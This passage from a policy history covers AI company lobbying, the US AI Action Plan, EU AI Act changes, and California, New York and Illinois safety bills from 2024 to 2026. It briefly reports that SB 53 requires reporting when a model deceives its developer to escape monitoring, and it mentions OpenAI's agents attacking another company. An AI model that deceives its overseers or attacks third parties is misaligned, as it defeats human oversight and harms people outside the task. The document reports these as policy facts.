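*How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the administration received more than 8,000 submissions when it invited public comment on a planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) opened its submission with quotations from Trump and from Vance's Paris speech. It wrote that American companies were approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking.

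OpenAI cited competition with China to support a long list of requests. It wanted the federal government to override state rules on the security of frontier models, and it complained that state legislatures were considering 781 AI bills. It wanted copyright law to keep allowing companies to train models on other people's work. It also asked for faster permits for power lines and data centers, government help with financing, quicker federal purchasing, and export rules that would let more countries buy American chips.

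Altman had wanted a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI now proposed a "purely voluntary" partnership with the Commerce Department, in which companies would share information in return for protection from state rules. The proposal discussed weapons, cyberattacks and espionage, but did not mention extinction or the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

Anthropic (2025) asked for more government involvement. It wanted the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, set up under Biden, and to build up the government's ability to test models for national security risks. It thought the law should require developers to test their models if testing produced evidence of critical risks. It also wanted tighter controls on chips, including the H20, which Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing rules. Like OpenAI, it asked for more electricity and faster federal adoption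 of AI. It estimated that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027 and proposed building 50 gigawatts of power capacity for the industry by then.

Anthropic was less consistent about when powerful AI would arrive. In the submission, it wrote both that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On its website, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It cited Amodei's 2024 essay but left out his caveat that powerful AI might take much longer.

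OpenAI and Anthropic both cited DeepSeek's R1 model, but in support of different policies. OpenAI argued that American developers should be freed from state laws and copyright claims. Anthropic reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious, and argued that the government should therefore test models. People who agree that China is close behind can still disagree about which of these policies to adopt.

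### Is there a race, and can anyone win it?

The argument for developing AI quickly depends on three claims: that the race has a finish line, that China is trying to reach it, and that slowing down would let China win.

Ruschemeier (2026), in *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, argues that the race metaphor wrongly implies an end point that one country can reach first, judged by measures such as processing speed, and that it pushes aside questions of law, sustainability and social values. The administration's language partly supports her argument. A White House statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* compared the contest to the space race, which had a clear end point in the Moon landing. But in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls for the United States to "achieve and maintain" dominance,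 which implies that the contest continues after a country takes the lead.

Amodei gave a better reason to think that a lead could be decisive. In a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek, he argued that AI systems can eventually help build smarter AI systems, so a country with a temporary lead might turn it into a lasting one. If he is right, the race ends when AI speeds up AI research so much that nobody can catch the leader. That point may never come if rivals can copy, steal or independently rediscover the leader's methods.

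The claim that China is racing for AGI is partly true. The 2030 date matches a goal the Chinese government set in 2017, to become the world's main center of AI innovation. The goal covers a whole industry, including factories and public services, and China could achieve it without building AGI. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is aiming for AGI. OpenAI put the government's target and the pursuit of AGI in one sentence, which makes a national industrial plan sound like a race to build AGI.

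Figures in OpenAI's submission suggest that some burdens on developers would cause only a short delay. OpenAI stated that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If state laws and license fees used up 10 percent of a developer's resources, the loss would be log₁₀(1/0.9), or about 0.046 of a tenfold step. OpenAI also stated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year. If the cost of building models falls as fast, the developer would make up the loss in 0.046 years, or about 17 days.

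OpenAI could answer that even small differences in intelligence are worth a great deal, since it also claimed that their economic value grows faster than exponentially. It could add that money cannot fix some delays. A transmission line can take ten years or more to complete, and companies need electricity to train models, so the argument is much stronger for power lines than for copyright.

OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use any data and American companies lost fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying of copyrighted work. But American companies could still buy licenses for much of the same material. The figure of 781 state bills also exaggerates, because most bills never become law.

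A race also carries risks that neither submission took into account. OpenAI had warned in its own charter that a race could leave too little time for safety. If developers rushed and built a system that nobody could control, it would matter little which country built it.

### The Action Plan, request by request

The administration published its plan, *Winning the Race*, on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the plan's recommendations, which readers can compare with what the companies asked for in March.

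| Request | Result | What the administration put in the plan | Did it already favor this before March? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt state rules on frontier model security (OpenAI) | Partly adopted | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds; no preemption | It opposed heavy regulation but had not proposed preemption |
| Protect training on copyrighted work (OpenAI) | Not adopted | Nothing on copyright | No clear position |
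| Keep a revised version of Biden's three-tier rule for chip exports (both) | Not adopted | Export packages of American technology for allies | Under review |
| Faster permits for data centers and power (both) | Adopted | Exemptions from environmental review; use of federal land | Yes |
| More AI in government (both) | Partly adopted | Models for federal employees who could use them; no faster security approvals for suppliers | Yes |
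| Keep or rework the AI Safety Institute and test models for security risks (both) | Adopted | The renamed institute should test frontier models with their developers | Unclear |
| Restrict the H20 chip (Anthropic) | Not adopted | Nothing on the H20 | Undecided |
| Stop chip smuggling (Anthropic) | Partly adopted | Location checks and more monitoring abroad; no required agreements with host countries | Yes, in general |
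| Help AI companies protect their models from theft (Anthropic) | Partly adopted | Cooperation with developers; new standards for high-security government data centers | No clear position |
| Measure AI's effects on the economy (Anthropic) | Partly adopted | A research hub, and studies using data that agencies already collect | No clear position |

Faster permits and wider government use of AI cannot be counted as effects of the companies' submissions, because Trump had already begun to act on both. He declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, and that same week he ordered officials to revise Biden's rules on how agencies use AI. The companies knew the administration already had these goals. Anthropic commended it for making energy supply a "Day 1 priority", and OpenAI endorsed several ways of financing data centers that it said the administration had proposed.

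The rest is hard to credit to either company, because Just Security found that submissions from companies, think tanks and other groups converged on energy and infrastructure, preemption and export controls. OpenAI's submission also carries a standard notice that the government may reuse its contents in the plan without attribution. Chris Lehane, who signed it for OpenAI, told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible", which suggests that the company had other ways to make its case.

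Model testing is the item in the table that the companies most plausibly influenced. In March it was uncertain whether the AI Safety Institute would survive under Trump. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July the administration gave it a central role in testing American and Chinese models. Both companies had asked for something like this, but so had others. Only records of how officials drafted the plan could show whose requests influenced it.

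Comparing a company's requests with government policy can give different results at different dates. The administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, a month after Anthropic asked it to, so in May the request would have looked successful. The administration reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump.

Supporters of selling the chips also appealed to the race, arguing that Chinese developers who relied on Nvidia would strengthen the American company's hold on the world market. When the plan came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable" and wanted the world to keep running on American technology (White House, 2025). Anthropic also wanted America to win, but thought that selling the H20 would waste the country's advantage, because Chinese companies could not make a chip with the same memory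 bandwidth, which limits how fast a model can produce answers.

OpenAI got some support on copyright outside the plan. In a speech the same day, Trump said that companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from. He took up OpenAI's position but did not ask agencies to act on it.

Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission. Some do, but it overstated the overlap. It cited the plan's public inquiry into federal regulations that hold back AI, which also covers rules on private businesses, while Anthropic had asked the government to remove barriers to the government's own use of AI. The company also regretted that the plan did little to make developers report publicly on safety testing, though in March it had asked the administration only to "encourage" them to share more information.

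### Essays with no rival in them

Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on June 10, between OpenAI's submission and the plan. He began, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can turn back, so the metaphor makes it sound as if humanity has already made a decision about AI. Altman expected systems that could have original insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He thought people would adapt, as they had adapted to earlier technologies.

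The essay does not mention China. Altman hoped that superintelligence would not be too concentrated in any one person, company or country, which is odd because his company had just asked the government to make sure American AI prevails. He could reconcile the two by arguing that American companies would share the technology more widely. Even so, he told general readers about a future arriving for everyone, while his company presented AI to the White House as a contest.

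On July 30, a week after the Action Plan, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published "Personal Superintelligence", a letter of about 600 words. He wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly so far, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He too left out China, and presented other companies as Meta's rivals. He accused them of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave people living on handouts from the proceeds. Meta, he wrote, would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to help with their own goals.

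Zuckerberg expected the rest of the decade to determine whether superintelligence empowers individuals or replaces much of society, and Meta was offering the first. This left people a choice about how to use superintelligence, but he didn't discuss whether to build it. He mentioned safety only briefly, saying that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released for anyone to download.

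### A forecast in Brussels

European officials were also beginning to repeat forecasts that AI would soon approach human reasoning. At the Paris summit, von der Leyen said that "some expect" this within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). On May 20 she told a conference on the EU budget, without attributing the forecast to others, that "now we expect this to happen already next year". *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reports that she contrasted this with officials' earlier expectation of around 2050.

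Von der Leyen used her forecast of human-level AI by 2026 to argue for a flexible EU budget. The Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes her next sentences, in which she said that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period and that the budget would have to respond fast. She did not mention weakening the AI Act in that passage.

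The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. After about three months, the Commission replied that the claim was based on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The reply named Amodei, Altman, Huang and Yoshua Bengio. So the accusation that Combs reported, that von der Leyen had relied on the three executives, is mostly right but leaves out Bengio, who works at a university.

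L'Indipendente also reported that one link in the Commission's reply contained a ChatGPT address, and that the campaigners complained about this to the European Ombudsman. If a member of staff used a chatbot to find sources after the request came in, the list shows how the Commission defended the sentence but may not show what the speechwriters had read in May. The case is still better documented than most, and it is clear evidence that a government adopted a belief from chief executives, because the government named them as its source.

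More than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen in November to withdraw the statement, and the number of signatories later passed 200. A spokesperson replied that the Commission was "not predicting human-level AI next year", only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. That is hard to reconcile with "we expect", though approaching human reasoning is less than matching it. The forecast has since held up well. The scientists' complaint about its source was stronger, because the Commission regulates two of the companies whose executives it cited.

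Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, found a similar expectation in the Commission's AI Continent plan, which says the next generation of models should bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The plan mainly covers investment in computing and adoption, so the expectation appeared in European spending policy before it could have influenced any change to the AI Act.

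### How the EU loosened its AI rules

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on November 19, 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), it promoted the package as a way to cut businesses' compliance costs, with savings of €5 billion by 2029. Competitiveness was therefore an official reason for the changes, but this doesn't show whether AI companies' forecasts led the Commission to adopt it.

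Much of the competitiveness case came from Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, whose September 2024 report warned that Europe was falling behind economically. The report came out before Amodei's essay on abundance and eight months before von der Leyen's forecast. In October 2025, von der Leyen listed the "exponential growth of artificial intelligence" among the reasons to keep carrying out Draghi's recommendations (LaPresse, 2025). The companies' forecasts seem to have added urgency to a policy she had already adopted.

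Companies were supposed to show that their high-risk systems complied by following technical standards, but the private bodies responsible for writing those standards missed their August 2025 deadline. That delay would have made some postponement likely even if no executive had mentioned AGI. Ruschemeier thinks that hype clearly influenced the changes, but she also describes the delay and names geopolitical tension, shifting majorities and economic trends. Bieker and Nolan's *European AI FOMO* gives more weight to the Commission's fear of missing out on AI. Neither account separates the AI companies' influence from the other factors.

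The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and national governments gave final approval at the end of that month, according to EUbusiness's *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new regulation moves the deadline for high-risk uses such as hiring and education from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, as Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reported. High-risk AI built into regulated products has until August 2028. The duties largely remain, and a duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026.

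Lawmakers also made the Act stricter in one way, by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which many other groups signed, had asked them to reject the AI changes entirely, partly because the changes would weaken protections for medical AI. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were "more cosmetic than real".

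The postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models, which had started to apply in August 2025, so OpenAI and Anthropic still had to meet them. It mainly benefited businesses that build or use AI for high-risk purposes, including many European ones. This fits the competitiveness explanation better than the idea that American AI companies wrote the changes for themselves.

### Does talk of AGI close off debate?

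In 2025, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, published a broad attack on this kind of argument. The institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over everything else. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who played down the climate harm from data centers on the grounds that people were unlikely to solve climate change by themselves and AI might do it. Anyone who accepts this reasoning can justify almost any present harm by a future benefit, without explaining how the benefit will come about.

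AI Now argues that treating AGI as inevitable also changes who counts as an expert. If people believe AGI will soon transform medicine, its developers can seem better qualified than nurses to plan the future of hospitals. The same belief gives governments an excuse not to deal with harms from existing systems. Warnings of catastrophe do not help, in AI Now's view, because they make AI look even more powerful and reduce the debate to whether to speed up or slow down.

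This argument rested partly on doubt that AGI was near. AI Now cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It also pointed to the Strategic Computing Initiative, which achieved little after the US government spent a billion dollars on it in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan.

Progress since then has supported the companies' forecasts. *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (European Commission, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts advised the EU's AI Office in 2026 and found frontier models close to exceeding what existing tests can measure. About three years earlier, such models had trouble with simple tasks. Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026 looks much better than the 2050 estimate it replaced, and Anthropic's date for powerful AI no longer looks like a sales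 pitch. The researchers in the survey may still be right that scaling alone would not have been enough, since developers also found new training methods. But a government that planned in 2025 for slow progress would have been poorly prepared.

AI Now's other complaint still holds, because even a correct forecast can be a poor reason for a policy. The same European experts went on to recommend more computing power, easier access to capital, and legal certainty about using copyrighted and personal data for training. Rapid progress makes those questions more urgent, but it does not determine how much authors should be paid or who should pay for new power lines. It could equally justify bringing the rules for high-risk AI into force sooner.

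## 2024 to 2026: state bills as a test of the companies' words

A company can call for AI regulation in a speech without committing itself to much, but when it writes to legislators about a bill with deadlines and fines, it has to show which duties it would accept. The frontier labs faced this test in 2024, when California's legislature took up SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's bill on catastrophic harm from AI.

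### SB 1047 and the companies' letters

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a plan for managing the risks. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year.

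OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though the bill was milder than the licensing agency Altman had requested in 2023. Under the bill, developers would have done the testing themselves and needed no license.

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that frontier models raise national security questions, which belong to the federal government. It also said that federal rules would help the United States keep its advantage over China, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener answered that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, except that OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing safety plans that deal with weapons. It did not object to the plans themselves.

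OpenAI's preference for federal rules is consistent with Altman's testimony, but none of the three bills in Congress that it supported in its letter would have made it test a model or ask permission to release one. One bill backed the federal AI Safety Institute, another gave researchers access to computing power, and the third paid for AI education. Seven months later, the company asked the White House for a voluntary partnership and protection from state rules.

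Anthropic took longer to decide. In July 2024 it offered to support SB 1047 if the legislature changed it substantially (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted companies to publish safety plans but choose the contents themselves, and the state to punish companies mainly for lying about their plans or ignoring them. A company would share liability for a catastrophe if its plan was poor and had contributed to the harm. Anthropic also wanted to drop a proposed state agency and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents.

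Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a first product had revealed many ambiguities, so a state agency might easily require the wrong precautions. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but liability is a weak deterrent for the largest disasters. A company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Anthropic partly allowed for this by letting the state act early against "imminent, catastrophic risks", though somebody would have to notice them in time.

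Wiener accepted many of the changes. On August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. He also warned that serious misuse of AI could be one to three years away and doubted that Congress would act in time (Anthropic, 2024). Amodei was asking for a law because of the danger he described in public, but a lighter one than Wiener had originally written.

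Meta complained that the bill would require companies to meet standards that "don't exist" and would put unrealistic duties on those that let anyone download their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google predicted that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The startup incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. But developers risked a perjury charge only if they lied to the state about a model's design or testing, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The Markup also noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had written little about the bill's protections for whistleblowers, though supporting them would have placed almost no burden on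 the companies.

Fortune (2024) reported that Musk, whose company xAI would have had to obey the law, said it was "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill because of the "risk to the public". Hinton and Bengio also supported it.

### What Newsom took from the letters

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. His message responds to most of the arguments.

| Argument | Who made it | Narrative | Newsom's response |
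|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules would hold back innovation | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Y Combinator | Abundance | Agreed |
| China would benefit | OpenAI and other opponents | Race | Did not mention it |
| Only the federal government should regulate frontier models | OpenAI | Race, in part | Disagreed |
| The science is too immature for fixed rules | Anthropic, Meta, members of Congress | None | Agreed |
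| Rules should depend on how people use AI | Other opponents | None | Agreed |
| The dangers are science fiction | Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group | Rejects existential stakes | Disagreed |
| California should act before a catastrophe | Anthropic, Wiener | Existential stakes | Agreed, but rejected this bill |

Newsom did not use the race narrative in his veto of SB 1047, although the bill's opponents had used it all summer. An article in Fortune (2024) listed a Chinese lead in AI among the opponents' main predictions. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers took the lead in open models despite the veto, which suggests that their lead depended little on SB 1047.

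Newsom (2024) also rejected the position that California has no role in regulating AI's national security implications, a position close to OpenAI's main argument, and dismissed people who say "there's no problem here to solve". Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) had described the bill as lawmaking based on "science fiction fantasies".

Newsom's most distinctive objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had argued this, and it was nearly the opposite of Y Combinator's complaint, since a law covering smaller models would have affected more startups. The public letters don't show which company, if any, suggested it.

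Of the companies' arguments, Newsom is most likely to have picked up the one about innovation, but he was using it before most of these letters. At a symposium in May, he warned against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object". Companies also borrowed words from politicians. Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from the Bay Area, told Wiener in an August 7 letter that companies might leave the state or withhold their models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and OpenAI quoted her two weeks later. In another letter on the committee Democrats' site, members of Congress called AI safety "an unsolved technical challenge", which is closer to Newsom's insistence on science and evidence than anything OpenAI wrote.

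### From SB 1047 to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write rules for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the resulting working group. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about safety, that outsiders check their claims, and that the state collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

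| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Has to meet a standard of reasonable care | The company decides what is in it, publishes it and has to follow it |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published risk assessment |
| Shutting a model down | The developer has to be able to do it | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
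| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Cloud providers | Have to check customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model | No requirement |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Nearly every provision that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model was dropped, and most of what remained concerns disclosure. Of the dropped provisions, mandatory audits lasted longest. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed requiring them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

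SB 53 looks a lot like the proposal in Anthropic's letter of July 2024. It lets companies write their own plans, creates no new regulator, and gives them 15 days to report incidents, as Anthropic had requested. But the EU's AI Act also gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report most serious incidents, so Wiener's staff could have found the number there. SB 53 also leaves out shared liability after a catastrophe, which Anthropic had called "the core of the proposal" and which was supposed to make it safe to give companies this flexibility.

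The existential-stakes narrative did affect the law. Companies must report an incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Few legislators would have thought of this requirement before 2023, though they could have learned of the danger from academics as easily as from companies.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Anthropic (2025) said it would prefer federal rules but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". In 2025 OpenAI also cited rapid progress, but as a reason for states to stand aside. It had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed European or federal arrangements. OpenAI and Meta both welcomed SB 53 after he signed it. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon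 Valley Leadership Group had opposed the bill in July.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned developers from deploying a frontier model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic had thought too short for California. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

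In spring 2026, while Illinois legislators were considering a frontier safety bill called SB 315, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over another bill, SB 3444. It would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes caused by their models if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that it would still reduce serious risks and would help states avoid conflicting rules. Anthropic opposed it. Of all the companies' positions on state bills, OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the hardest to reconcile with its statements in 2023, because the company had told the public that its technology could cause catastrophes and then supported limiting its liability for them.

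### The attempt to overrule the states

Preemption means that a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that 50 sets of rules would help China win. Earlier that month he had chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", at which Altman told senators that it would be hard to comply with so many sets of rules. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the moratorium on similar grounds.

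Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times*, arguing that AI was changing too quickly to freeze the law for a decade. He suggested a national transparency standard instead. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, similarly objected that nobody could know what AI would be capable of in ten years. But the opponents who mattered most in the Senate had other concerns. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted states to be able to protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Many state officials in both parties didn't want to lose their powers.

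On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. Still, the vote shows that concerns about children and states' rights outweighed the race narrative in a Republican Senate, even though the White House and much of the industry supported that narrative.

In December 2025, after Republican leaders failed to get preemption into a defense bill, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that went further than the AI Action Plan. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The order describes AI as a race with adversaries, so the White House had clearly adopted that narrative. But a president can't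 repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

In Congress, supporters of preemption began offering more in return. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft also included audits twice a year and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

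By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block models is close to what Altman requested in 2023 and the ban that California and New York had dropped. It returned after a year in which models became much more capable and Anthropic published its own proposals for federal testing, and it is difficult to tell how much each contributed.

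It was one of many competing proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted preemption or a general law on frontier AI. The next attempt will probably have to satisfy Democrats, who won control of Congress in November.

### Super PACs and the 2026 elections

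A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed, with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. The network wanted light national rules that override state laws. It also set out to punish lawmakers who pushed for state rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

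A rival network, Public First, supports stricter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. The condition keeps Anthropic's money out of campaigns, but the donation can also free up other donors' money for campaigns.

Leading the Future made an example of Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's figures. Sledge put the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Despite the larger spending on his side, Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors defeated Bores without getting a nominee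 friendlier to them on AI. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

The advertisements made little use of the companies' visions of the future. The best-known ones against Bores attacked his past work at Palantir, a data company that supplies software to the immigration authorities, although the network's donors include a Palantir co-founder. Many others praised candidates for ordinary partisan positions and did not mention AI. A non-profit linked to Leading the Future ran a separate campaign about AI's benefits and the need for one national standard, but the network's consultants evidently did not expect talk of abundance or the race with China to win votes.

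*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on the 2026 elections, most of it before November. Late in October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". The same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger about data centers helped shape several important races. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

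### Separating words from money

The election results don't show how much the money mattered. Most of the candidates the super PACs supported held safe seats, so a high win rate isn't evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) makes this point about the networks' undefeated record in races that were never in doubt. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) looks at the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. The side that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs backed had lost nine of them, with $74.7 million spent on losers and $28.3 million on winners. But most of the total came from the cryptocurrency industry, and it was a bad year for Republicans, who might have lost by more without the help.

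The effects of narratives and money are easiest to tell apart when the two favor different outcomes. Large companies and investors lobbied against SB 1047, while its supporters relied mainly on the argument about catastrophe, and the state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1. So warnings could carry a bill through a legislature against richer opponents. The governor accepted the warning but vetoed the bill. The moratorium failed even though it had both the race narrative and most of the money behind it.

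Lobbying can also work without changing anyone's beliefs. Newsom may have expected a veto to please donors, or worried about tax revenue, and then chosen the most respectable reasons from the letters he had received. His veto message would look the same whether or not those reasons had persuaded him. His calendar and earlier drafts of the message would be better evidence, especially if they showed that the objection about smaller models came from a particular visitor.

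A super PAC can influence legislation without winning any election, by frightening legislators out of proposing bills. Voting records would hardly show this. Researchers could compare how many AI bills legislators introduced before and after Leading the Future attacked Bores, and check whether those planning to run for Congress became more cautious than others. Interviews with legislators' staff would help rule out other reasons for any change.

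The RAISE Act may be the best case to study, because both the version the legislature passed in June 2025 and the one Hochul accepted in December are public. Between those dates, companies lobbied her office, the super PAC Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, and Trump signed his order against state laws. If her staff removed the ban on risky models before the super PAC's announcement and Trump's order, neither could have caused the removal.

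## 2026: from warnings to proposals to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei thought that nobody could stop AI development or even slow it substantially. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and at the end of November he outlined a law requiring it to. He explained these positions in four essays on his website, where he usually publishes his highest-stakes messages, as Weinberg noted in *AI’s ‘Pacing’ Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*. In the same months, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Either event could have changed policy without the essays.

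### From disclosure to the power to block a release

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January, Amodei described the dangers of AI at length but asked legislators for fairly little, mainly disclosure rules like California's SB 53 and tighter controls on chip exports. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of the essay but wished its calls to action were stronger. In his summary, Amodei warned that AI might kill everyone but wanted people to be careful not to ask for anything too burdensome. Mowshowitz also thought the essay caricatured people who are more worried than Amodei.

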